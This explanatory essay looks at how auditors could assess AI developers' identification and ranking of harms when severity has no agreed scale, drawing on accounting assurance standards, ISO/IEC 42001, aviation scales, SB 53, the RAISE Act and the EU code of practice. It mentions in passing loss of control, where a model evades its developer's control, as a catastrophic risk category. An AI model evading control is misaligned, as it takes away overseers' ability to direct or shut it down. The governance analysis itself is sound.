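# Auditing how AI developers identify and rank harms when severity has no agreed scale

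## What the auditor is asked to judge

Companies that build advanced AI systems have to work out what harm those systems could do. A chatbot might help someone plan a cyberattack, give a sick person bad medical advice, or score job applicants in a way that disadvantages women. No company can study every possible harm with equal care, so each decides which harms to list and which to work on first. Regulators, customers and investors increasingly want an independent auditor to check whether a company does this well. But for most of these harms, there is no agreed scale of how bad or how likely they are, so the auditor has no correct ranking to compare with the company's.

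The *developer* is the company whose list is being audited. The *auditor*, a person or body independent of the staff who drew up the list, judges how they did it and reports a conclusion.

Written policies for this work date from September 2023, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on these frameworks. Developers still largely choose which harms to consider. Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3 of its policy concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks" that Anthropic itself chose.

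### One harm, from first notice to mitigation

Risk management standards divide the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies that sequence to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. In one of its examples, a criminal group with moderate resources wants to extort small companies with ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses an AI model to harvest staff email addresses, write the program and compose convincing messages that trick employees into opening it. Each step now takes less skill and time, so the group attacks more often and succeeds more often.

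During planning, before anyone has thought of ransomware, the developer decides which systems and uses it will consider and how much risk it will accept. Then somebody notices the harm, perhaps an investigator who reads misuse reports or a security tester who gets the model to write the messages. The developer adds it to the *harm register*, its list of the harms its systems could cause, with their ratings and ranking.

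Next, analysts rate the harm's severity and likelihood. *Severity* is how grave the harm would be if it occurred, how many people it would affect, and how hard it would be to undo. *Likelihood* is how probable the harm is over a stated period and level of use. The level of use matters because a harm with a one-in-a-million chance per conversation will happen about a thousand times in a service that handles a billion conversations.

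To rank harms, the developer must also choose a rule for comparing them. In an invented example, a developer expects its model to lead to 300 extra ransomware attacks a year at an average loss of $200,000 each, or $60 million a year in total. It also sees a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the model helps someone black out a regional power grid at a cost of $20 billion, which is an average loss of $20 million a year. Ranking by average loss puts ransomware first, and ranking by the worst case puts the grid first. Both rankings are arithmetically correct, but the top-ranked harms get the testing time and the safeguards, so the choice of rule determines which people the developer protects first.

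OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices align with new legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A ransomware attack on a small firm would fall far below that threshold, but the definition allows for other severe harms, so someone at the company has to decide whether a thousand such attacks count.

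Part of OpenAI's ranking is visible, along with the reasons for it. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over others in the weapons category because biological threats have higher potential severity. It estimates severity and probability for three of its four categories, but not for harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to sway an election. It describes its approach to manipulation as still at an early stage and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it. That may well be right, but it means nobody can yet use ratings to rank manipulation against the other categories. If the risk that remains after mitigation exceeds what OpenAI accepts, it commits to withholding the model until further measures bring the risk down.

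### Who relies on the auditor, and for what

*Assurance* is an independent conclusion, based on evidence and stated criteria, that lets others rely on what an organisation says or does. Most of its vocabulary comes from accounting, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board sets out the general rules in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). Assurance involves three parties: whoever is responsible for the matter under examination, the practitioner who examines it, and the intended users of the report. For a harm register, these are the developer, the auditor, and the people who rely on the result, perhaps an insurer, a regulator or a hospital considering buying the system. The developer may also use the report, but it cannot be the only user.

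In accounting, "audit" ordinarily means assurance on financial statements, as IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains. Writers on AI use the word more broadly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use it for work in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. They warn that if this work is left to developers, safety staff can come under pressure to sign off in time for a launch, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts.

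*Criteria* are the standards against which the auditor measures the process. Without suitable criteria, readers can interpret the same conclusion differently. IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction and another by repeat purchases over the following three months. The same customers could look satisfied on one measure and dissatisfied on the other. IAASB says criteria should be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results, and this is the hardest requirement to meet for AI harms.

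The auditor then needs enough evidence of good enough quality. For a harm register, that might mean earlier drafts, test results, and the minutes of a meeting where the developer moved ransomware from fifth place to second. The IAASB's definition of a misstatement includes omissions, so a register that leaves out a harm can be wrong even if every entry is accurate.

Auditors work at two levels of confidence. *Reasonable assurance*, the level given by an audit of financial statements, is high but not absolute because, as IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) notes, auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The auditor reports it as a positive opinion that the process met the criteria in all material respects. *Limited assurance* is lower, and the auditor reports it in negative form, stating that nothing came to their attention to suggest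 that the process failed the criteria. It ranges from just above the level likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential, up to just below reasonable assurance, so two reports with the same negative wording may rest on very different amounts of work. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion may have to say so in a *disclaimer of opinion* or withdraw from the engagement.

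An auditor cannot make up for a lack of suitable criteria by offering only limited assurance, because the IAASB considers criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance to be unsuitable for limited assurance too. Limited assurance requires less work, but the auditor still has to measure against something.

### A field that has a benchmark

A *severity benchmark* is an agreed external scale or reference value for checking a severity rating. Aircraft certification has one. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on large aircraft, sorts failures into five categories by their effects and pairs each category with an acceptable probability.

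| Category | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | About 1 in 1 billion |

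Suppose an engineer rates an aircraft fault as major, and a reviewer finds that it could kill one passenger. The fault is then hazardous by definition, however grave the engineer considers a single death, and the manufacturer has to show that it is about a hundred times rarer than a major fault is allowed to be. The manufacturer also can't choose a more lenient scale, because the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for everyone. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with AI.

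The scale has limits even in aviation. The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines and generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. For emergency evacuation equipment, it drops the probability requirement because evacuations can come about in too many ways for anyone to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An auditor of AI harms also lacks a workable scale for most of the harms in the register, and usually has no such requirements to check against.

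### Why most AI harms lack one

The auditor's task is hard partly because past events are poorly recorded. Ziosi and colleagues point to a lack of relevant historical data on loss of control. More familiar harms leave some evidence, but public collections such as the AI Incident Database cannot require anyone to report incidents, and developers disclose little about how people use their models. An auditor who wants to calculate a rate for AI-assisted ransomware therefore lacks reliable counts of both the attacks and the uses to divide them by. AI also has no accepted unit of exposure comparable to flight hours in aviation.

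Even with better records, developers would still have different kinds of harm on one list. Ransomware costs money, a biological attack kills people, manipulation wears down public trust, and discrimination violates rights. Ziosi and colleagues observe that such harms may seem incommensurable when a developer tries to combine them, and that harms to rights are hard to estimate clearly even in words. The FAA avoids this problem because its scale covers only what a failure does to an aircraft and the people in or near it. An AI developer can put ransomware losses in dollars, but there is no agreed way to compare those dollars with ten thousand job applications that a model unfairly marked down. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a risk estimate in the form of a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. One of its examples is "unlikely" paired with "high" impact, but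 two developers can mean quite different things by "high".

AI systems also change faster than anyone can calibrate a scale to them. Developers alter the model and its surrounding software, and users find new uses for both, so Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Developers' pre-release tests do not solve this problem, because they mostly measure what a model can do, and a capability causes harm only through how someone uses it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international risk standards and found that the frameworks often left implicit what the developer meant by risk, why it chose its thresholds, and how a test result translated into severity and likelihood. Developers could fix much of this by writing down their reasoning, but that would not provide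 data on harms that have never occurred.

These repairs would not resolve disagreement about values. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five conditions for deciding which dangerous capabilities to track: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Each makes sense for a company deciding what to prepare for, but together they favour sudden disasters over slow damage that is hard to measure, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news. Someone who worries most about slow damage would choose other conditions, and more data would not show either side to be wrong.

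### Two meanings of "outcome"

An auditor could check whether the developer's staff carried out and documented prescribed steps, which is called *procedure-based assurance*. In *outcome-based assurance*, the auditor instead judges the process by what it produced, taking the developer's circumstances into account. This second term is easy to misunderstand because "outcome" can refer to two different things.

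In outcome-based assurance, "outcome" means the results of the process, which are the harm register and its ranking. This matches accountants' usage, since the IAASB calls the product of any evaluation against criteria its outcome. In everyday speech, though, the outcome of a safety process is whether anybody got hurt. A harm that has occurred is a *realised harm*.

The auditor is asked to judge the developer's register of harms, and the harms that later occur can be a misleading guide to its quality. Suppose one developer never thought of ransomware, but criminals happened to ignore its model for a year. No harm followed, yet the register had a serious gap on the day of release, and an auditor could have found it that day. Suppose another developer listed a major ransomware attack, reasoned carefully, and put the chance at 5 percent for the year, and the attack then happened. The attack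 alone does not discredit the rating, because events with a 5 percent chance happen one time in twenty. An auditor who looked only at realised harm would pass the first developer and fail the second. For the gravest harms, that auditor would also have to wait for a catastrophe before reporting on it. Realised harms can still serve as evidence about a ranking, particularly when there are many of them.

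The auditor has the developer's register and knows its business, but has no correct ranking to compare the register against. Some rankings are still better than others. If a company sells a coding model and its register omits cyberattacks, the auditor can see that this is a mistake without knowing whether ransomware should rank above or below attacks on the power grid. It is unclear whether judgements like this can support a finding that the process was adequate, one that a second auditor would also reach and that strangers could safely rely on.

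## Judging a risk process by its steps or by its results

Two auditors are more likely to agree about steps than about results. If a developer's policy calls for a risk meeting every quarter, an auditor can usually check the minutes to see whether the meetings took place. To judge the harm register, an auditor has to decide what the developer should have found, and another auditor may decide differently. Financial auditors already make similar judgements about the companies they audit, and an auditor of AI harms could borrow part of their method.

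### What a certifier checks

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. To show that it meets the standard, a company hires a certifier to audit it and issue a certificate. In July 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, so that certifiers would do this work consistently (ISO, 2025). NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, lists the rules they must follow in its checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

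The first audit has two stages. In the first, the certifier reviews the documents that describe the system's design, including the company's risk assessment and AI policy. In the second, it checks whether the company has put the system into effect and follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. Auditors return in each of the next two years, and the company has to recertify in the third. If they find a fault, they must tie it to a specific requirement and set out the evidence.

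That last rule protects the developer, which knows in advance what the auditor will ask for and can contest a finding by pointing to the requirement. A second auditor with the same file should also reach much the same answer.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is also fairly short. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, gives the time estimates in ISO/IEC 42006. A company that designs and deploys its own AI needs 5 auditor days if up to ten people work on it, and 13 if 126 to 175 do. Two auditors could finish the larger audit in under seven working days. Certifiers also have to consider the risks of the company's products, but the calculation starts from headcount, so a ten-person team building a protein design tool starts with the same five days as one building a photo filter.

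Procedures also change more slowly than models. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate audits of governance, such as who can stop a release, as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date. They rate audits of a model's behaviour as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because users keep finding new ways around its safeguards. A three-year certificate is therefore easier to justify for procedures than for a harm register, which the next release may make outdated.

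A developer can follow every step of its risk process and still identify the wrong harms, and an auditor who checks only the steps would pass it. Suppose a third of the questions a company's chatbot receives are from people asking about their health. Each quarter the company holds a risk workshop, fills in the template and gets a director's signature. Everyone who attends is a security engineer, and all forty harms in the register involve hackers. Nobody has considered that a patient with chest pain might stay at home because the chatbot said it was indigestion.

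The certifiers' rules give an auditor some grounds to object. According to NABCB's checklist, certifiers must ensure that the risk assessment adequately reflects the company's activities, and an auditor who noticed the health questions could argue that this assessment does not. But the checklist contains no method for deciding what is adequate. Certifiers must also judge whether the system is effective, which largely means whether the company can expect to achieve its own stated objectives. If those objectives concern only security, the chatbot company may be achieving them. An auditor who thinks the ranking is poor but can't cite a requirement is allowed to record an "opportunity for improvement" but not to recommend a specific solution.

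Auditors certifying a company under ISO/IEC 42001 mostly check its procedures, though a determined auditor can also look at results. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, so a hospital should not read it as a finding that the company's chatbot is safe.

### The complaint about paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power made a broader version of this criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often cannot examine an organisation's work directly, so they examine its own system for controlling that work. The organisation then learns to produce records that auditors can check. Staff at the chatbot company might tidy their templates before each audit. The auditor would then see better evidence every year, and the audit report would reassure its readers, even though the register was as bad as before.

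A practical reply is that no auditor can repeat all of a developer's risk work, and without records an outsider has to take the staff's word for which harms they considered and why they rejected some of them. Records can also show what staff would rather not mention, such as a severity rating lowered the day before a launch. On this view, records are valuable evidence, but auditors are wrong to treat good records as proof of a good process.

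That reply works only if auditors look beyond the records. The IAASB gives financial auditors two reasons to do so. It lets them accept a sound risk process that a company has never written down, and it requires them to follow up when they find a risk that the process should have caught. Auditors could still treat this as paperwork and report no missed risks without looking for any. Audits of sustainability reports and online platforms provide some evidence of how often this happens.

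### What a financial auditor does about a missed risk

The follow-up rule comes from ISA 315 (Revised 2019), the IAASB's standard on finding where a company's accounts might be wrong. The Australian edition, AUASB's *ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2020), does not differ from the international text. A misstatement is *material* if it could reasonably affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

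Paragraph 22 requires the auditor to understand how the company identifies business risks that bear on its financial reporting, assesses their significance and likelihood, and deals with them. The auditor then evaluates whether that process is appropriate to the company's circumstances, considering its nature and complexity.

Paragraph 23 applies when the auditor finds a risk of material misstatement that management failed to identify. Suppose a manufacturer starts renting out machines it used to sell. It could record the whole price of a sale at once, but it must spread rental income over several years. Management's list of risks leaves out the risk that staff might record rentals as sales, and the auditor notices it while reading the new contracts.

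The auditor now has to decide whether the company's process should have caught this kind of risk. It should have, because renting was the biggest change in the business that year. The auditor must then find out why the process missed it. Perhaps the sales team designed the rental contracts and never told the finance staff who keep the list of risks. The auditor uses the explanation to reconsider the earlier evaluation of whether the process suits this company.

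The reason for the gap can point to other gaps. If finance staff never hear about new contracts, they may have missed the risks in every other contract the sales team has changed. If they knew about the rentals and one person made a mistake, the rest of the list may be fine.

Paragraph 23 also protects companies from being judged in hindsight. If the auditor discovers that a long-standing customer has been forging delivery papers, and nobody had reason to suspect it, the auditor must still address the risk that the accounts are wrong. But the auditor need not treat the missed forgery as a fault in the company's process.

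According to NABCB, a certifier's auditors must not suggest why a fault arose or how to fix it. The company analyses the cause, and the certifier reviews the analysis. This helps keep certifiers from becoming consultants to the companies they certify. But under those rules, an auditor who needs to know why a harm is missing from a developer's risk register would have to wait for the developer's explanation.

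The financial auditor's method suits a field without a severity benchmark, because an auditor can spot an omission even when nobody knows the correct ranking. The chatbot company's auditor can see that bad medical advice is missing from the register. Once the auditor learns that only security engineers attend the workshops, they have reason to suspect that the register also omits harms to children or to people who ask the chatbot about their debts.

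This approach leaves a lot to the auditor. The AUASB says that whether a process suits a company is a matter of professional judgement, and gives the example of an owner-manager who watches competitors and market changes but rarely writes anything down. An auditor can accept that process after talking to the owner. Similarly, a weekly discussion of dangers might be enough for three people who make a transcription tool for journalists, but would hardly be enough for a developer with hundreds of millions of users. Many developers fall between these two, and reasonable auditors will disagree about them.

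The AUASB requires auditors to collect evidence without favouring what supports the company's account. For a harm register, that means looking for missing harms as well as checking the entries.

### How the rule carries over to sustainability reports

The IAASB carried much of this method into ISSA 5000, its standard for assurance on sustainability reports, which applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The full text appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). Sustainability reports are a closer match for AI harms than financial accounts, because they may have to cover a company's effects on society and the environment as well as its own finances.

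The auditor's duties depend on the level of assurance. Paragraph 115L covers the company's risk process under limited assurance, and paragraph 115R covers it under reasonable assurance.

| | Limited assurance (115L) | Reasonable assurance (115R) |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must understand | The results of the risk process | The results, and how the company identifies, assesses and addresses risks |
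| How the auditor finds out | By asking people | By asking people and by other means, such as reading the minutes of a risk committee |
| Whether the auditor must judge the process | No | Yes, against the company's circumstances |

The limited version concentrates on results but does not require the auditor to judge the process by them, so it is not a form of outcome-based assurance. Reading the results without studying how the company reached them can also mislead. Suppose two developers have identical harm registers, but one spent months on the work while the other copied a rival's published list. An auditor who reads both registers and asks a few questions may not be able to tell which developer did the work. The difference will appear when the developers launch new products and only one of them knows how to update its register.

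In outcome-based assurance, the auditor still examines how the developer arrived at its risk register, but an orderly process cannot make up for a register that leaves out obvious harms.

ISA 315 requires the auditor to find out why a company missed a risk, but ISSA 5000 does not. Paragraph A368 of ISSA 5000, which is guidance, says only that missing a risk of a kind the process should have caught "may be an indicator" that the process does not suit the company. The IAASB's implementation guide, which is not binding, calls an unsuitable process "likely" in that situation. It also warns that a company that has identified no risks may have a poor process. Anyone writing rules for AI audits would do better to copy the ISA 315 duty, because knowing why a company missed a risk is often more informative than knowing only that it did.

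Under paragraph A366 of the guidance, an auditor who sees possible deficiencies in a company's process may conclude that the company is more likely to have overlooked matters it should report. Paragraph A402 lists further warning signs, including the omission of important matters that the company had to report and the inclusion of unimportant ones that obscure the rest. If an auditor checked only for omissions, a developer could satisfy the auditor by listing 400 harms, from biological weapons to mildly offensive poems, but its staff would then have trouble seeing which ones needed attention.

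### When the rules leave the choice to the company

Paragraph A383 of the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text describes a related process, by which a company decides what to put in its sustainability report. Auditors have to understand this process even under limited assurance. Managers make the choices and may favour what suits them. The risk of misstatement may fall when the law or reporting framework specifies in more detail what the company must report, which leaves managers less room for bias.

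Managers have little to decide when a law requires their factory to report the cubic metres of water it used last year. They have more discretion when the factory must report whichever of its effects matter most, because they can decide that a polluted river is a minor issue. The auditor then has more to examine, as the next paragraph of the standard states.

AI developers make most of the choices about how to identify and rank harms themselves, because there are few detailed rules. By the IAASB's reasoning, an auditor should therefore expect a higher risk that a harm register is incomplete or slanted, and should plan to do more work on it. The lack of detailed rules also leaves the auditor with less to measure the register against.

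Lawmakers could narrow the developer's choices by prescribing a list of harms. If the law required the four categories in OpenAI's governance framework, for example, any auditor could spot a missing one. But a developer might then assess only those four and overlook other harms, such as its model unfairly marking down job applicants. Part of the audit would also go back to checking boxes, and the list would omit any harm lawmakers hadn't foreseen. A prescribed list is still useful as a minimum, provided the auditor also asks what other harms this particular developer should have found.

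### The internal auditor's test

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine or for a contractor it hires, but they report directly to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers who run the risk process. Gomez and colleagues report that the auditors' professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, sees assurance as being about whether an organisation's governance, risk management and control processes are effective.

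Under the institute's 2017 standards, internal auditors had to judge whether risk management was effective by assessing whether the organisation's objectives fitted its mission, whether it had identified and assessed its significant risks, and whether its responses matched the amount of risk it was willing to take. They also had to check that information about risks reached the people who needed it in time.

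A company could not pass this test only by holding its meetings on schedule, because the auditor had to ask whether it had found its significant risks. The question about objectives would also help in auditing the chatbot company. A certifier might accept objectives that cover only security, but an internal auditor could ask why a company whose chatbot answers health questions has no objective about giving safe answers.

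The test is less helpful for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because it judges this by the organisation's own appetite for risk. That makes sense when a company is deciding how much of its shareholders' money to risk on a new factory. But many of the people an AI system might harm are neither shareholders nor customers, and nobody has asked them how much risk they will accept.

Internal auditors should have much better access to information than most outsiders. Gomez and colleagues also see a possible role for them under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the code must assign responsibility for assurance that their processes for managing the gravest risks are adequate. The board must receive the results, but the code does not specify who does the work. Gomez and colleagues find that outside assurance at frontier developers now consists mostly of security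 certificates and tests of particular model capabilities, with little evidence that it covers company-wide governance.

### Where the accounting rules stop

The accounting standards cover a different kind of risk. Under ISA 315, the auditor looks for risks that could make the accounts wrong, and the company's own list covers threats to its objectives and strategies. A harm to the public matters only if it affects the accounts or those objectives and strategies. If the chatbot's advice sends home a patient who is having a heart attack, the financial auditor may care about a lawsuit that the company has failed to record, but the accounts may be entirely correct if the family never sues.

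ISSA 5000 comes closer because a company's report can cover its effects on other people, but the auditor still gives a conclusion on the report. A company can also report on its safety controls, and the standard gives controls over health and safety at work as an example. An AI developer could likewise publish an account of how it identifies harms and have an auditor examine it. But if the criteria required only an accurate description, a developer could pass by truthfully describing a bad process. The criteria would also have to require the process to be fit for its purpose.

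Financial auditors can also recover from a wrong judgement about the risk process. They evaluate the process early in the audit to decide what to test next, and if it looks poor, they can examine more invoices, contracts and bank records. Their published conclusion is about the accounts. An auditor of a harm register can examine test results and reports of misuse, but has no records comparable to bank statements for harms that have never occurred. The judgement about the process becomes the audit's conclusion, so it needs stronger evidence than the same judgement in a financial audit.

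Finally, ISA 315 depends on a threshold that AI lacks. The duty to follow up applies to risks of *material* misstatement, and for sums of money the auditor can usually set a figure above which an error matters. An auditor can see that the chatbot company should have listed bad medical advice. It is less obvious whether leaving the chatbot's slightly worse answers in Portuguese off the register is serious enough to count against the process, and the auditor has to decide that without an accounting rule.

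## Choosing criteria when severity has no agreed scale

An auditor needs criteria for assessing the harm register even when there is no agreed threshold for what matters. Accounting standards limit which criteria an auditor can use, and an auditor who finds no suitable ones is supposed to turn the work down.

### When the auditor has to say no

Before accepting a sustainability engagement, the auditor uses paragraph 78 of ISSA 5000 to check whether there are criteria for everything the audit will cover, where they come from, whether they are suitable, and whether readers will be able to see them. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, an auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable must raise the problem with whoever is hiring them. If nobody can fix it, the auditor must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless a law compels them to accept it, in which case the report must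 not refer to the standard. An auditor who discovers the problem midway must consider withdrawing, and can't give a clean conclusion if they stay.

The rule still allows an auditor to accept part of the job. If suitable criteria exist for whether a developer has identified its cyber risks, but not for whether it has ranked them correctly against manipulation, the auditor could report on the identification alone. But the standard also warns against a scope that leaves out information significant to users' decisions. A hospital that wants to buy a chatbot might learn very little about it from a report on only the harms that are easy to audit, and might not notice that important information was missing.

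### Five tests for a criterion

Under ISSA 5000, as under the IAASB's general standard, the auditor tests criteria for five qualities: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, also lists them in its guidance on assurance. Their relative weight in a particular audit is a matter of judgement.

*Relevant* criteria produce information that helps users make decisions. They should also address uncertainty, for example by requiring a company to disclose how uncertain a figure is. This is useful for AI harms because an auditor can insist that a developer give a range and explain it, even when nobody can say what the right number would be.

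*Complete* criteria cover everything that could reasonably change a user's decision. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text specifically mentions topics that are harder for companies to measure. Criteria that covered only harms with a test score would therefore be incomplete, because they would leave out manipulation, which OpenAI does not yet rate.

*Neutral* criteria do not exclude a topic just because it makes the company look bad, and they stay the same from year to year unless there is a good reason to change them. A series of changes that all improve the results is a warning sign. If a developer starts counting only deaths after a year with many injuries, the auditor should ask why.

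*Understandable* criteria are clear to the people who rely on the report. Those people also need access to the criteria and need to know which version the auditor used.

*Reliable* criteria, which different auditors can apply with reasonably consistent results, are the hardest to find for AI harms. Under paragraph A339, the auditor also considers whether the definitions have little or no ambiguity and allow enough precision. The criterion "The register ranks harms in order of severity" meets none of these conditions. If a register lists twenty deaths from bad medical advice and ten thousand unfairly rejected job applications, one auditor might rank them by number of deaths and another by number of people affected.

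The standard calls for reasonably consistent results, not identical ones, and leaves room for professional judgement. It does not specify how much disagreement is too much. ICAEW's version refers to consistency among "similarly qualified practitioners", which may be hard to apply to AI. A biosecurity researcher and a discrimination lawyer may both be well qualified to judge a harm register, yet disagree about nearly every ranking in it.

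### Catastrophe thresholds in California and New York

The most precise numbers available to an auditor come from two American states. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. Either more than 50 people must die or be seriously injured, or the property damaged or lost must be worth more than $1 billion. The model must also do one of three things:

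- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definition. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

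These laws help an auditor judge where a developer sets the threshold for "catastrophic" harm. If a developer reserves the word for events that kill 500 people, the auditor can point out that California's threshold is about a tenth of that. The laws help much less with the rest of the register, as some hypothetical incidents show.

| Incident | Does it fit California's definition? |
|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody | Yes |
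| A similar attack kills 50 people and injures nobody else | No |
| An unsupervised model destroys $2 billion of property in one cyberattack | Yes |
| A criminal gang steers a model through an attack that does the same damage | Probably not, because people supervised the model |
| Gangs use a model in 10,000 ransomware attacks that cost $200,000 each | No, because no single incident is large enough |
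| A model unfairly marks down 10,000 job applications | No |

An auditor who sorted a register by this definition would rank 51 injuries above 50 deaths. The definition would not help them rank the incidents that fall outside it, which include losses of $4 billion. It also would not help them rank the incidents that qualify, because an attack that kills 60 people and one that kills 60,000 both count as catastrophic.

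The number 50 is also a product of negotiation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original law set the threshold at 100 or more people, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100. The billion-dollar threshold did not change. Lawmakers were deciding which risks the law should cover, and a cut-off for that purpose doesn't need to imply anything about how to compare people with property. They almost certainly didn't intend the two figures as an exchange rate, which would value a victim at about $10 million in the earlier versions and about $20 million in the final ones.

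California's lawmakers also left out many harms on purpose. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The state's Department of Technology must consider every year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but it has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk.

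Both states also let large developers define the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, though developers must describe those thresholds. Large developers must also send New York summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines. New York could soon have a useful collection of assessments, but each company will have used its own thresholds.

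### How far the European code goes

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more useful to an auditor of harm identification, because it covers how a developer should look for harms. It sets out what developers who sign its safety chapter must do.

A developer always has to consider four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also compile a wider list by considering risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it must draw on include major accidents, discrimination, the concentration of power and animal welfare. For this list, it also considers what it knows about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. It then decides which risks are systemic and develops scenarios for how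 each could happen.

An auditor can check much of this without a severity scale. For example, an auditor can fairly easily tell whether a developer never considered fundamental rights or ignored reports of near misses, and two auditors should usually agree about both.

The developer could exclude a common harm when it narrows the list to systemic risks. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The chatbot company whose security engineers forgot about health questions could argue that bad medical advice isn't specific to advanced models, because older, weaker chatbots gave it too. If that argument succeeded, the company could comply with the code and still omit from its register the harm its users were most likely to meet.

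Developers must also set criteria for how much risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, they define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose the acceptable level themselves but have to fix it in advance, so they cannot loosen it just before a launch. An auditor can check when they set it. But developers set the tiers for each risk separately, so a model in the second tier for cyberattacks and the third for biological weapons is not necessarily more dangerous in biology. Developers must also judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, and the code has no formula for adding up the separate risks.

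The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests that tiers could instead reflect the harm a system is expected to cause, with particular safeguards for each tier. It argues that defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will take. That is an advantage, and such tiers would also make different dangers easier to compare. But someone would first have to express deaths, stolen money and unfair job rejections in the same unit, so the proposal requires the severity scale that the auditor lacks.

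The code is most helpful where it separates two questions that developers must answer about their own frameworks at least once a year after release. The first is whether the company has followed its framework. The second is whether the framework is adequate, meaning appropriate for the risks of its models as people use them now and will probably use them over the next 12 months. The second question is close to the one used in outcome-based assurance, but it is still too loose as a criterion. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and two auditors could accept that definition and reach opposite conclusions about the same register.

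### The developers' own frameworks

Developers' frameworks are often more specific than the law about what the company will test and when it will act, but they change quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), published in November, lists the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September of that year, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since moved to version 3, and OpenAI published an additional governance framework in May 2026. If an auditor writes that a process "met the company's framework", readers therefore need to know which version.

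Frequent revision is reasonable when models change this fast, but it makes neutrality harder to judge. SB 53 helps a little by requiring a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The auditor can compare several years of changes to see whether they tend to make the company's models look safer.

OpenAI's framework covers the same four risks that the European code names, so an auditor who compared OpenAI's register with both would largely be repeating the same check on the choice of categories. Anthropic chose a few "particularly salient" catastrophic risks to study closely, which leaves open how it should rank everything else.

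### Scale, scope and whether anyone can undo the harm

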